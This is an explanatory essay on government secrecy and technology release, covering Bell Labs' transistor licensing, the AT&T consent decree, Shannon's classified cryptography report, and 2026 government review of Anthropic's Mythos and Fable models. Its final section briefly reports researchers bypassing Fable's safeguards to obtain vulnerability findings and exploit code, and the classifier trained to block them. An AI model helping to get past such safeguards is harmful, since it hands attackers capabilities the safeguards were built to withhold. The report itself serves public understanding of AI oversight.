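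The lists of licensees and symposium attendees differ slightly. AT&T's separate list of licensees has 35 names. It includes Telefunken, which did not sign until December 1952, and Hughes, which signed in April but is not on the attendance list. General Electric and Westinghouse attended the symposium but are not on the licensee list, perhaps because they had rights under older patent agreements. The Computer History Museum's *1952* also includes Sony in the audience, probably wrongly, since Sony had no licence until 1953.

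AT&T's dates show that most of the companies that took a licence had decided to do so before the symposium. At least 18 signed in February or March and another 14 in April, the month of the symposium, which leaves two or three that signed later. Nagler and colleagues, however, write that more than 30 companies decided to take a licence after the symposium.

The number of days is easier to reconcile. The symposium ran from Monday, April 21, to Tuesday, April 29, which makes the nine days given by the Computer History Museum. The official history lists six days at Murray Hill and two in Allentown, which makes the eight days PBS reports. The extra day was presumably a free Sunday.

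### The Cookbook becomes public

Bell Labs printed the proceedings of the April symposium in two volumes called *Transistor Technology*, which engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook". The Computer History Museum gives almost the same nickname to the 1951 book. Engineers may have used it for both, but it fits the 1952 volumes better because they explained how to make transistors.

According to Linda Hall Library, the proceedings were at first classified for reasons of national security, even though a dozen foreign companies had attended the talks. Much of the subject was also becoming public in other ways. In May 1952 Bell Labs issued *Present status of transistor development* (1952), whose title closely resembles that of Morton's opening talk at the restricted symposium eight months earlier. That November the journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers, which was open to any subscriber,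 published its *Transistor Issue* (1952), with 48 papers on transistor materials, construction and circuits.

Officials had lifted the restriction on the Cookbook by 1958, when D. Van Nostrand published *Transistor Technology* in three volumes for general sale, and they may well have done so earlier. If the Cookbook was marked Restricted, as the 1951 talks apparently were, officials had to reconsider its classification when President Eisenhower abolished that level in December 1953. They could have raised it to Confidential, but this would have been hard to justify for methods that Siemens and Philips had been free to use for more than a year.

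## What the transistor licences did for later invention

The semiconductor industry grew quickly after Bell Labs began licensing the transistor in 1952, but it might have grown quickly anyway. To estimate the licences' effect, Nagler and colleagues compared Bell's transistor patents with similar patents that other companies owned. They counted how many later patents cited each one, as a measure of how much other inventors had built on it.

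### How the comparison works

A patent cites earlier patents related to its invention, so a patent with many citations has probably been useful to many inventors. Citations are easy to count and have been recorded consistently since 1947, but they are an imperfect measure. Patent examiners add some of them, so an inventor may never have seen a patent cited in his own. Citations also don't measure production. Hughes Aircraft never put its licensed transistors into production, but if it had patented an improvement, that patent would have counted as much as one from a company that sold millions of transistors.

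Nagler and colleagues started with 110 patents, all published by 1952, from 20 Bell Labs researchers who had contributed to the transistor. They excluded 27 that wartime secrecy orders had delayed, and found good matches for 72 of the other 83. Their broad definition of a transistor patent includes Russell Ohl's patent on an early solar cell. The average patent in the matched group dates from the early 1940s, years before the transistor existed. The main estimate therefore mostly concerns the semiconductor research that surrounded the transistor.

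Each match was another company's patent from the same year and technology class, with the same number of citations in the five years before 1952. Many belonged to General Electric, RCA or Westinghouse. Without the licences, patents cited equally often until 1952 would probably have continued to be cited about equally, so a later gap could be the licences' effect. The obvious weakness is that nothing else was quite like the transistor. The most cited comparison patent covered television equipment, and the second most cited covered a fuel-injection spark plug.

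### The rise after 1952

Until 1952, other companies cited the transistor patents and the comparison patents at similar rates. From 1953, the transistor patents gained 2.02 extra citations for every 1.48 that the comparison patents received, an increase of about 135%. With only 72 patents, this estimate is imprecise, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 65% to 210%. The gap narrowed after 1956 but remained in 1965.

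More than 40% of the extra citations came from patents in a different technology class from the Bell patent they cited. Almost all the extra citations came from inventors who had never patented for Bell or worked with anyone who had. A table in Nagler and colleagues' paper shows that young, small companies made 30% of the extra citations, compared with 44% of the citations to the comparison patents. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that such companies were responsible for a disproportionate share of the increase.

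Some of the 135% increase may reflect growing interest in transistors in the early 1950s that would have come without the licences. To check this, Nagler and colleagues looked at citations of the same Bell patents by IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had cross-licensing agreements with Bell and so gained few new rights from the 1952 licences. If a general boom had caused the increase, these three companies' citations should have risen about as much as everyone else's. They rose by much less, which suggests that the licences mattered. But when the economists used the three companies as the baseline instead of the matched patents, the estimated effect was only half to three-fifths as large.

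### Teaching or permission

Licensees got both patent rights and Bell's lessons in manufacturing. To find out which mattered more, Nagler and colleagues obtained AT&T's lists of symposium guests and early licensees and matched them by hand to the owners of later patents.

Companies that attended the 1951 or 1952 symposium cited the transistor patents about seven times as often as expected from the comparison patents, while companies that attended neither cited them about twice as often as expected. The first licensees had the largest increase, to about ten times the expected level. Bell's teaching does not account for all of this, because companies that asked for a place, or that Bell and the armed services picked, were already more likely to work on transistors.

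About 60% of the extra citations came from companies outside the small group that had attended a Bell symposium or held one of the first licences. So a company could build on the transistor without attending one of the symposia, though some of these companies, such as Sony, bought licences later.

Nagler and colleagues think that these outsiders learned from Bell's patents and from its books on the symposia. The books are unlikely to explain the first few years, since the 1952 volumes did not go on general sale until 1958. Journals and engineers who changed jobs probably helped more. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later connected Bell's liberal licensing with the departures of Gordon Teal and William Shockley, and said that the antitrust suit had allowed independent semiconductor companies "to really get started".

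The study also can't show whether the licences led to more inventions or only to earlier ones. Jack Kilby attended the April symposium for his employer, Centralab, and later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one piece of semiconductor. Somebody else would presumably have invented it eventually. Nagler and colleagues argue only that Kilby would probably not have done so by 1959 without the licences.

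Anyone could already read the main transistor patents before 1952. That year, companies gained permission to use them and, in some cases, lessons in how to do so. The 135% therefore doesn't measure how much invention military secrecy would have prevented. If the services had classified the transistor in 1948, outsiders would also have lost access to the patents and scientific papers, which could have done more damage. But General Electric and the French group were capable of a good deal on their own, which might have limited the damage.

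A direct test would compare similar inventions that officials had kept secret or released at random, and nobody has run such an experiment. The economists reasonably dropped the 27 patents that had been under secrecy orders, the only ones in the collection that the government had deliberately held back, because their late publication would have distorted the citation counts. Even these patents would not have made a fair test, since officials chose them for their military importance.

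### How the Defense Department helped AT&T

The licences did not end the antitrust suit that had encouraged AT&T to offer them. The Department of Justice wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing manufacturers. It also wanted AT&T to buy its equipment through competitive bidding and to license all its patents.

The Defense Department did not want AT&T, one of its most important suppliers, broken up. With the department's support, AT&T obtained a freeze of the case in early 1952 on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). After President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title misnames Western Electric),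 defence officials also asked Stanley Barnes, the new head of the antitrust division, to drop it. AT&T was building missiles and managing Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the department believed that a break-up would make the company less able to meet urgent military needs.

Justice officials hinted in private meetings in 1953 that they might drop the break-up, but they needed a concession that would keep them from looking soft on monopolies. The Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In mid-1954 the company offered to license all its patents at reasonable royalties. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in a memorandum to Brownell that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

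Investors seem to have thought AT&T was getting a good deal. By early 1954 its shares had outperformed those of other large companies by about 11%, with a jump in March, when Brownell and AT&T's managers discussed how to settle. The settlement itself, in January 1956, hardly moved the price.

The House *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959) called the result "devoid of merit" and blamed both the Defense Department's lobbying and Brownell's lack of interest in pursuing the case. Barnes defended the result, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough. The new administration was friendlier to business and wanted to clear a backlog of antitrust cases, so it might have settled without Wilson's help. Still, AT&T remained intact, as the Defense Department had wanted.

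### What the consent decree required

The settlement was a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that ends a suit without a trial. It required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had their own agreements. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, partly because of Bell's war work.

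The decree also barred AT&T from any business other than telecommunications, though Western Electric could go on making equipment for the government. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that AT&T had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that made sound equipment for films.

AT&T had a reason to delay its pending patents, because any granted before the cut-off date of January 24, 1956 would be free for everyone to use, while later ones could still earn royalties. Watzinger and colleagues found that, starting in the first half of 1955, Bell's pending patents were granted more slowly than those of other companies, and they interpreted the delay as deliberate.

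For the transistor, free licences seem to have made little difference. Nagler and colleagues found no further rise in citations after 1956, and concluded that access to the patents had mattered more than the price. This makes sense because the royalty had been only 2% since 1953, or 20 cents on a ten-dollar transistor. But the evidence is not strong, because by 1956 the technology was moving past the patents in the study, so citations to them would have been falling anyway. The 1953 royalty cut came too soon after the first licences for anyone to measure its effect separately.

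Bell had never offered most of its other patents on the standard terms it set for the transistor. Companies had to negotiate for them, and Bell preferred partners with useful patents to offer in return, which put small companies at a disadvantage. The decree let small companies license these patents without negotiating.

### One estimate, step by step

To measure the decree's effect, Watzinger and colleagues used Bell patents published before 1949, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of them to about 70,000 patents from other companies. The results below are scaled to 1,000 patents in each group to make the calculation easier to follow.

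From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited 1,000 comparison patents about 183 times a year and 1,000 Bell patents about 179 times. From 1955 to 1960, the comparison patents received 119 citations a year, a drop of 64, because inventors cite old patents less. If citations to the Bell patents had fallen by the same amount, they would have dropped to 115 a year, but the actual figure was 135. The estimated effect of the decree is therefore 20 extra citations a year, an increase of about 17%.

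The 17% estimate depends on the assumed drop of 64. If citations to Bell's patents would have fallen more slowly than citations to the others even without the decree, the true effect is smaller. Some evidence counts against this. Citations to the two groups moved closely together before 1955, and the four large companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell's patents more. The gap also closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired and everyone could use the comparison patents for free too. Given the standard error, the effect could be between about 7% and 28%.

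The count starts in 1955 because companies could have heard about the likely terms by then. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the later journal article, dates the divergence to 1956 and values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

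Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%. Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor with free patents had hardly anyone to sell to. The journal version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

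The 17% is far below the 135% for the transistor. Nagler and colleagues attribute the difference to the transistor's usefulness in many fields, which is probably part of the reason. But the transistor licences also came with teaching, and they started when interest in the technology was growing fast. Many of the patents the decree freed were old, and some companies already had licences for them.

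Neither study estimates how much this openness harmed the armed services. The decree also let foreign companies use Bell's patents for free, but without the technical help available to American licensees. If a Soviet laboratory used one of Bell's methods in a radar set and never filed a patent, its work would not appear in the citation counts. The counts also would not show whether an American missile became more reliable because its manufacturer could choose among several transistor suppliers.

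## Shannon's secret cryptography report and its public version

Bell Labs kept the transistor out of the classification system, but some of its other research from the 1940s was secret from the start. In *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a secret report for a few colleagues, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1945) worked out how secure a cipher can be and how much intercepted text a codebreaker needs to solve one. The report also contained much of what became information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message carries and how efficiently people can transmit it. Shannon published most of this within about four years, the general theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and the theory of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The classified report and both papers survive, so readers can see fairly precisely what secrecy held back.

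### Wartime work on ciphers

Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987) reports that Shannon joined Bell Labs in 1941 and worked on cryptography. It also says that one of his theorems was behind SIGSALY, a huge speech-scrambling machine that let Winston Churchill talk securely to Franklin Roosevelt.

Simpler scramblers rearranged the frequencies of a voice, and a skilled eavesdropper could undo this. SIGSALY measured the voice many times a second and turned it into a stream of numbers. It added a random number from a phonograph record to each one. The receiving station played an identical record in sync and subtracted the same numbers. Operators used each pair of records only once, so an eavesdropper without the record heard only noise.

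Liversidge probably gives Shannon too much credit for this. SIGSALY went into service in July 1943, two years before Shannon's report, and Shannon recalled taking up cryptography only in about 1943 or 1944. The principle was also older, since Gilbert Vernam, an AT&T engineer, had in 1926 described a telegraph cipher that combined each letter of a message with a letter of key. Shannon's contribution was to prove that such a cipher is unbreakable if the key is random and never repeats. He may have shown colleagues the proof before he wrote it up.

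In 1943 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had helped to break German naval ciphers, visited Bell Labs to study its work on speech scrambling. He and Shannon had much in common professionally, but Shannon told the engineer Robert Price in 1982 that they "never talked about cryptography" and discussed the human brain and computing machines instead. Price's conversation with Shannon, published as Price (1984), is the best first-hand account of how the theory developed. Shannon did not explain why he and Turing avoided the subject, but the most likely reason is that wartime rules limited each person to what his own task required.

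Shannon dated his report September 1, 1945, the day before Japan formally surrendered. It has 111 pages of text, and its distribution list names 16 colleagues, all at Bell Labs, including John Pierce and H. S. Black, who would both soon be involved with the transistor. Someone marked the cover sheet Secret, then crossed this out heavily and replaced it with Confidential. A footnote in a retyped copy of the 1949 paper wrongly dates the report to 1946. The cover sheet has the 1945 date, and the report's serial number, MM-45-110-92, also includes the year.

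### Perfect secrecy

A cipher turns a message M into a cryptogram C, using a key K that the sender and receiver share. (Shannon wrote E for the cryptogram.) Shannon assumed that the enemy knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key. He also assumed that the enemy has some idea of what the message might be. Let P(M) be the probability that the enemy gives to a message before intercepting anything, and P(M|C) the probability that the enemy gives to it after seeing the cryptogram. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message and every cryptogram,

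P(M|C) = P(M).

In other words, the cryptogram tells the enemy nothing new about which message it contains.

Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no". Suppose the enemy thinks there is a 70% chance that a general will answer yes. The general and the receiver have already tossed a coin to choose between two keys. The first key turns yes into 0 and no into 1, and the second does the reverse. The enemy intercepts a 0. This could be a yes under the first key, which had a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or a no under the second key, which had a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance of a yes is therefore 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7, the same as before the interception.

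The general condition follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(M|C) = P(M) × P(C|M) ÷ P(C).

Here P(C|M) is the probability that message M produces cryptogram C, which is the total probability of all the keys that turn M into C. P(C) is the probability of getting C from any message. So P(M|C) equals P(M) for every message only if P(C|M) = P(C), so every message must be equally likely to produce a given cryptogram.

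Perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as possible messages, so a thousand possible messages need at least a thousand keys. Every possible message must be able to produce any given cryptogram that the enemy might intercept, so each message needs at least one key that turns it into that cryptogram. These keys must all be different, because if one key turned two messages into the same cryptogram, the receiver would not know which message the sender meant.

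It also explains why SIGSALY's operators could not reuse their records. If the general used the same coin toss for two answers, there would be four possible pairs of answers but still only two keys. An enemy who intercepted 0 twice would know that both answers were the same. Perfect secrecy requires the two sides to exchange as much key in advance as they will ever send in messages. Shannon thought this was reasonable for correspondence between the highest commanders, or when there were only a few possible messages, but a serious disadvantage for heavy traffic.

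### How much text gives a cipher away

Most ciphers use a short key repeatedly, so a codebreaker who intercepts enough text can in principle find the message. Shannon's formula for how much text is enough has two ingredients. The first is H(K), the codebreaker's uncertainty about the key:

H(K) = −Σ P(K) log₂ P(K).

P(K) is the probability of a key K. The formula multiplies each key's probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results for all the keys (Σ) and reverses the sign. Shannon called this kind of quantity entropy. If all the keys are equally likely, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

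The other quantity is D, the redundancy of the language per letter. If all 26 letters were equally common and came in random order, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information. English letters carry less on average because a reader can partly predict them. For instance, a *u* after a *q* carries almost no information. D is the difference between 4.7 bits and the average for English.

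Suppose that a codebreaker has intercepted N letters. There are 2^(4.7N) possible strings of that length, but only about one in 2^(DN) of them is plausible English. The codebreaker could try each of the 2^H(K) keys in turn. If the wrong keys produce more or less random strings, about 2^(H(K) − DN) of them will yield plausible English by chance. This number shrinks as N grows, and it falls to about one when

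N = H(K) ÷ D.

Shannon called this length the unicity distance. With much more text than that, almost certainly only the real message will make sense.

Newspaper puzzles often use a simple substitution cipher, which always replaces a given letter with the same substitute. The key is a shuffled alphabet. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to shuffle it, so H(K) is about 88.4 bits. Textbooks now usually assume that a letter of English carries about 1.5 bits, which makes D about 3.2 bits. The unicity distance is then 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. For a 20-letter message, the formula predicts about 22 million wrong keys that give plausible text, though many of these differ only in letters that the message does not contain. For a 40-letter message, the chance that any wrong key gives plausible text is about one in a trillion.

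Shannon reached nearly the same answer by a different method. He put the redundancy of English at 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or about 2.3 bits, because he counted only patterns that extend over about eight letters. With that figure, the simple formula gives about 38 letters. But a short message does not use the whole alphabet, so the codebreaker does not need the whole key. Shannon corrected for this and got about 27 letters. He also looked at actual cryptograms and found that with 30 letters there was nearly always a single solution, while with 22 (20 in the public version) it was usually easy to find several.

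In the summaries of both versions, he instead used the simple formula and gave a figure of about 30 letters. He got this figure only because he wrote the base-10 logarithm of the number of keys as 20. It is about 27, as the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie points out in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015). Shannon used a nearly correct value elsewhere in the report, but the mistake was still there in the 1949 version.

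A cryptogram with only one solution may still be very hard to solve. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would take about 3 trillion years to find the key to a simple substitution cipher. (He used about half the correct number of keys, so the figure should be about 6 trillion.) People can still solve such ciphers quickly, because they can test a guess about one letter without knowing the rest of the key. Shannon estimated that counting how often each letter occurs in a 200-letter cryptogram reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of about a trillion.

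The last part of the report therefore explained how to make ciphers laborious to break. Shannon suggested two methods, diffusion and confusion. Diffusion spreads the patterns of the message over long stretches of the cryptogram, so the enemy must collect far more text to detect them. Confusion makes the relationship between the key and the cryptogram so complicated that the enemy cannot work out the key one piece at a time. Cipher designers still use both terms.

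### What Shannon changed for the public

The 1945 report has about twice as many words as the 1949 paper. According to Diffie, it contains everything in that paper and much of the 1948 one. Shannon told Price that he had copied part of the 1948 paper word for word from the report.

The copied material was mostly about language. To imitate English, for example, Shannon opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He turned to another page, read until he found the same letter, and wrote down the one after it. Repeating this gave a text in which each pair of neighbouring letters was about as common as in real English. A version based on groups of three letters began "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE". Such experiments were useful both to codebreakers, who rely on the same patterns, and to engineers who wanted to send English text more efficiently. The 1948 paper also reused Shannon's proof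 that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that meets a few reasonable requirements.

Some of the cuts made for the 1949 paper look like the work of a security reviewer. In the report, Shannon had justified his assumption that the enemy knows the cipher by mentioning espionage, captured equipment and prisoners. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* says only that one must expect the enemy to find out eventually. It also omits a remark that spies or diplomats could use books and magazines as keys, a reference to a 1944 Bell Labs memorandum on ciphers by Harry Nyquist, and Shannon's comment that he could probably extend his methods to "speech secrecy systems", a category that included SIGSALY. The paper also leaves out a cipher device with 25 rotating disks, which resembled one the American army had used until the middle of the war.

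But these cuts hid little. Shannon still explained how to use every tenth letter of a book as a key, and cut only the mention of who might want to do so. He still listed digitized speech among the messages his theory covered. He kept the reference to the highest commanders, and added a footnote explaining that cryptographers took the word "enemy" from military applications. A censor trying to hide the paper's military origins would hardly have left these in. Shannon could have made all the cuts himself to shorten the paper for civilian readers. He also removed a discussion of the philosophy of probability, which had no military value.

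The public version also added a comparison between a cipher and a noisy telephone line. In both cases someone has to work out the original message from a distorted version, but with a cipher the sender distorts it deliberately. Shannon now called the base-2 unit of information a "bit", where the report had used "alternative". He also recalculated his main worked example, a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. After four intercepted letters there were two serious candidates for the original message, and in the new calculation the wrong one was more probable. In both versions, the fifth letter identified the right one.

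### Which theory came first

Diffie thinks Shannon came to information theory through his work on ciphers, although the order of publication suggests that he developed the theory first and then applied it to ciphers. Diffie points out that the 1945 report introduces the main ideas of information theory in order to study cryptography, and that Shannon promised in a footnote to develop them properly in a later memorandum.

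Price had suspected the same, but Shannon disagreed. He said he had begun with his Bell Labs colleague Ralph Hartley's paper on the transmission of information, which he had probably read as a student at the University of Michigan. In 1940, on a fellowship at Princeton, he started to treat information as a random process, beginning with the simplest message he could think of, the result of a coin toss. He did much of the later work at home during the war. He told Price that cryptography was "a way of legitimatizing the work".

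Shannon was recalling events from about 40 years earlier, and his claim that his most famous theory owed less to his war work was not a modest one. But there is some support for his account. Price refers to a letter about this research that Shannon wrote in 1939, before he joined Bell Labs. In the 1945 report, Shannon justified one result by the methods "used in the 'Information' paper", which suggests that at least a draft already existed. Diffie's evidence shows only which theory Shannon wrote up first, and he may have thought of them in a different order.

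Cryptography and information theory clearly influenced each other in Shannon's work. He agreed with Price that they were closely related, since one is about hiding information and the other about transmitting it, and said that working on ciphers had led him back to "the good aspects of information theory". This overlap probably made the report hard to classify sensibly. A reviewer could not have kept all of its mathematics secret without also withholding a theory of telephones and telegraphs, some of which Shannon had worked out at home before he took up ciphers.

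### Who released the report

In the 1949 footnote, Shannon described the work as a confidential report "which has now been declassified". Neither he nor Diffie says who declassified it. Bell Labs presumably had to ask one of the armed services, which held most of the power to classify.

The markings on the report make this more puzzling. Under one stamp, which cites a Defense Department directive, the document was to be "declassified after 12 years." The stamp cannot date from before August 1949, when the department got that name, and is probably from the early 1960s. So somebody seems to have still been treating at least one copy as Confidential after Shannon had published the contents in a journal. Perhaps some people who held copies never learned that the report had been declassified. Or officials may have cleared the paper for publication but not the full report, and Shannon's footnote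 was imprecise. One of the two typescripts that Diffie worked from came from a library at the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, where old markings could easily have stayed on documents after they no longer applied.

The full report remained little known for decades, even after secrecy was no longer the reason. Neil Sloane and Aaron Wyner left it out of their edition of Shannon's collected papers because they believed the 1948 and 1949 papers contained everything in it. Diffie had borrowed the agency's copy but admits he did almost nothing with it for thirty years, for much the same reason. He published a clean version in 2015.

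### Classification or Shannon's own pace

The general theory appeared almost three years after the report, and classification probably explains little of the delay. Shannon told Price that in 1945 he was not yet ready to write up information theory. He said cryptography was easier because "you could write up anything in any shape". The 1948 paper also went well beyond the report, adding his theory of noisy channels, which shows how much information a noisy line can carry with almost no errors. If Shannon could copy passages from the report into a public journal in 1948, when the report itself was still unpublished, its classification did not protect those passages very strictly.

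Shannon was also in no hurry to publish in general. According to Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented*, Pierce repeatedly told him that he should write up one idea or another, and Shannon reportedly replied, "What does 'should' mean?"

One piece of evidence points the other way. Shannon told Price's editors in 1984 that he had first submitted his early results on coding for publication soon after the war. He did not say where he sent them or what happened next. A journal may have rejected them, or Shannon may have withdrawn them to write something more complete. Someone at Bell Labs or in the services may also have objected, though Shannon never mentioned this to Price.

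Classification is a better explanation for the delay to the 1949 paper. Most of the text had been ready since September 1945, and the paper appeared in Bell's own journal, so the company did not have to persuade an outside editor. But it relied on the 1948 paper for its definitions of entropy and redundancy, so it made sense to publish that paper first. The first part of the 1948 paper came out in July, 15 months before the paper on ciphers. If Shannon would have waited for it anyway, secrecy can account for at most those 15 months, and he would have needed some of that time to cut the 1945 report to half its length.

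The delay probably did little harm. The people with the most use for a theory of ciphers worked for governments, and at least some American codebreakers eventually had the report itself. Few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1940s. Communications engineers lost more, since they had to wait until 1948 for a way to calculate how far they could compress a message, but Shannon himself seems to have caused most of that wait.

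British secrecy lasted much longer. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, told Price that Turing had brought a measure like Shannon's entropy into codebreaking as early as 1940. Good hinted at this in a book a few years after the war but could not discuss it openly until 1974. Price asked Shannon whether Turing had given him the idea in 1943, and Shannon answered, "Not at all!" If Good and Shannon were both right, Turing had been using a version of Shannon's central concept for about three years when he met Shannon, and neither discovered that the other had a similar idea.

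## Government review of AI models and findings before release

In 2026, American officials gained much more influence over when AI companies released their most capable models and how much the companies revealed about the models' discoveries. Bell Labs had told the armed services about the transistor before announcing it in 1948, but it didn't ask permission, and the services let the announcement go ahead. AI companies have also shown officials their work in advance, but officials have been much quicker to intervene. Government documents and company statements establish most of what happened, but some of the more dramatic claims, including one that the government asked companies to pause research, come only from unnamed sources.

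### Anthropic holds back Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that the software industry needed time to prepare. Instead of releasing the model to the public, it gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools.

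About 50 organisations had access at first. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The slow part was now confirming each flaw, telling the software's maintainers, and writing and distributing a repair. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had a limited head start.

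Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision, much as Mervin Kelly had declared the transistor "Bell Labs confidential", though mainly to protect patents. Like the transistor symposium of 1951, Glasswing gave outsiders access before the public. But the military services had nominated the companies that attended the symposium, while Anthropic ran Glasswing itself and consulted the government about expanding it.

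Bell's staged release ended with books that anyone could buy, but the latest version of Mythos is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public instead gets Claude Fable, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology.

The government may have been an early user of Mythos Preview. On April 19, Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

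### Testing by agreement

In May the government widened an existing arrangement for testing models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models not yet released.

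Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed. Evaluators can then measure the model's underlying capabilities, which an attacker could use by defeating the safeguards. They can run tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. CAISI's evaluators can try the model directly, whereas the officers who watched Bell's demonstration in 1948 had to imagine what a transistor might do in a radar set.

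The companies still decided what to release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a launch. This was close to Bell's practice of informing the government but making the decision itself.

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as concerns about national security grew. Senator Budd's office cited this report in its *CAISI Letter* (2026) and defended the centre's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies.

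### Thirty days' notice

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave the NSA the main role in judging models. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, along with classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

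Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1. It can first ask the government whether the model is covered. Officials run classified tests, so the company may learn only some of the results. If the director decides that the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned date, starting as early as September 1. The company and the government can also choose the banks and power companies together. The order sets no separate waiting period before the model's public release.

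An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI*. The final order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without a law to support it.

In principle, a company could still do as Bell did and tell the government its release date, then go ahead unless somebody found a legal way to stop it. But the procedure begins with the kind of question Bell deliberately avoided asking. The order makes one official decide about each model a company submits, and that official could expect more blame for wrongly letting a dangerous model through than for being too cautious.

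### The directive of June 12

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Officials therefore had much more warning than the military services had in 1948.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an unnamed official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard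 Lutnick later confirmed this when he publicly withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The department used its power to control exports. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", which is why the directive covered people working in Anthropic's American offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

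Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government could not have recalled the transistor this way after the *Physical Review* had printed the details. Fable could be withdrawn because its users had never received its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They sent requests to computers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and those companies could stop answering.

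According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws. It adds that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the June 12 statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tested could write equivalent code.

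If those tests were sound, the directive deprived attackers of little. But this account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which wanted its models back online, and the government has not published an equally detailed version. Officials may also have worried less about this technique than about what else someone might get past the safeguards. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

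To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the Amazon technique. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline.

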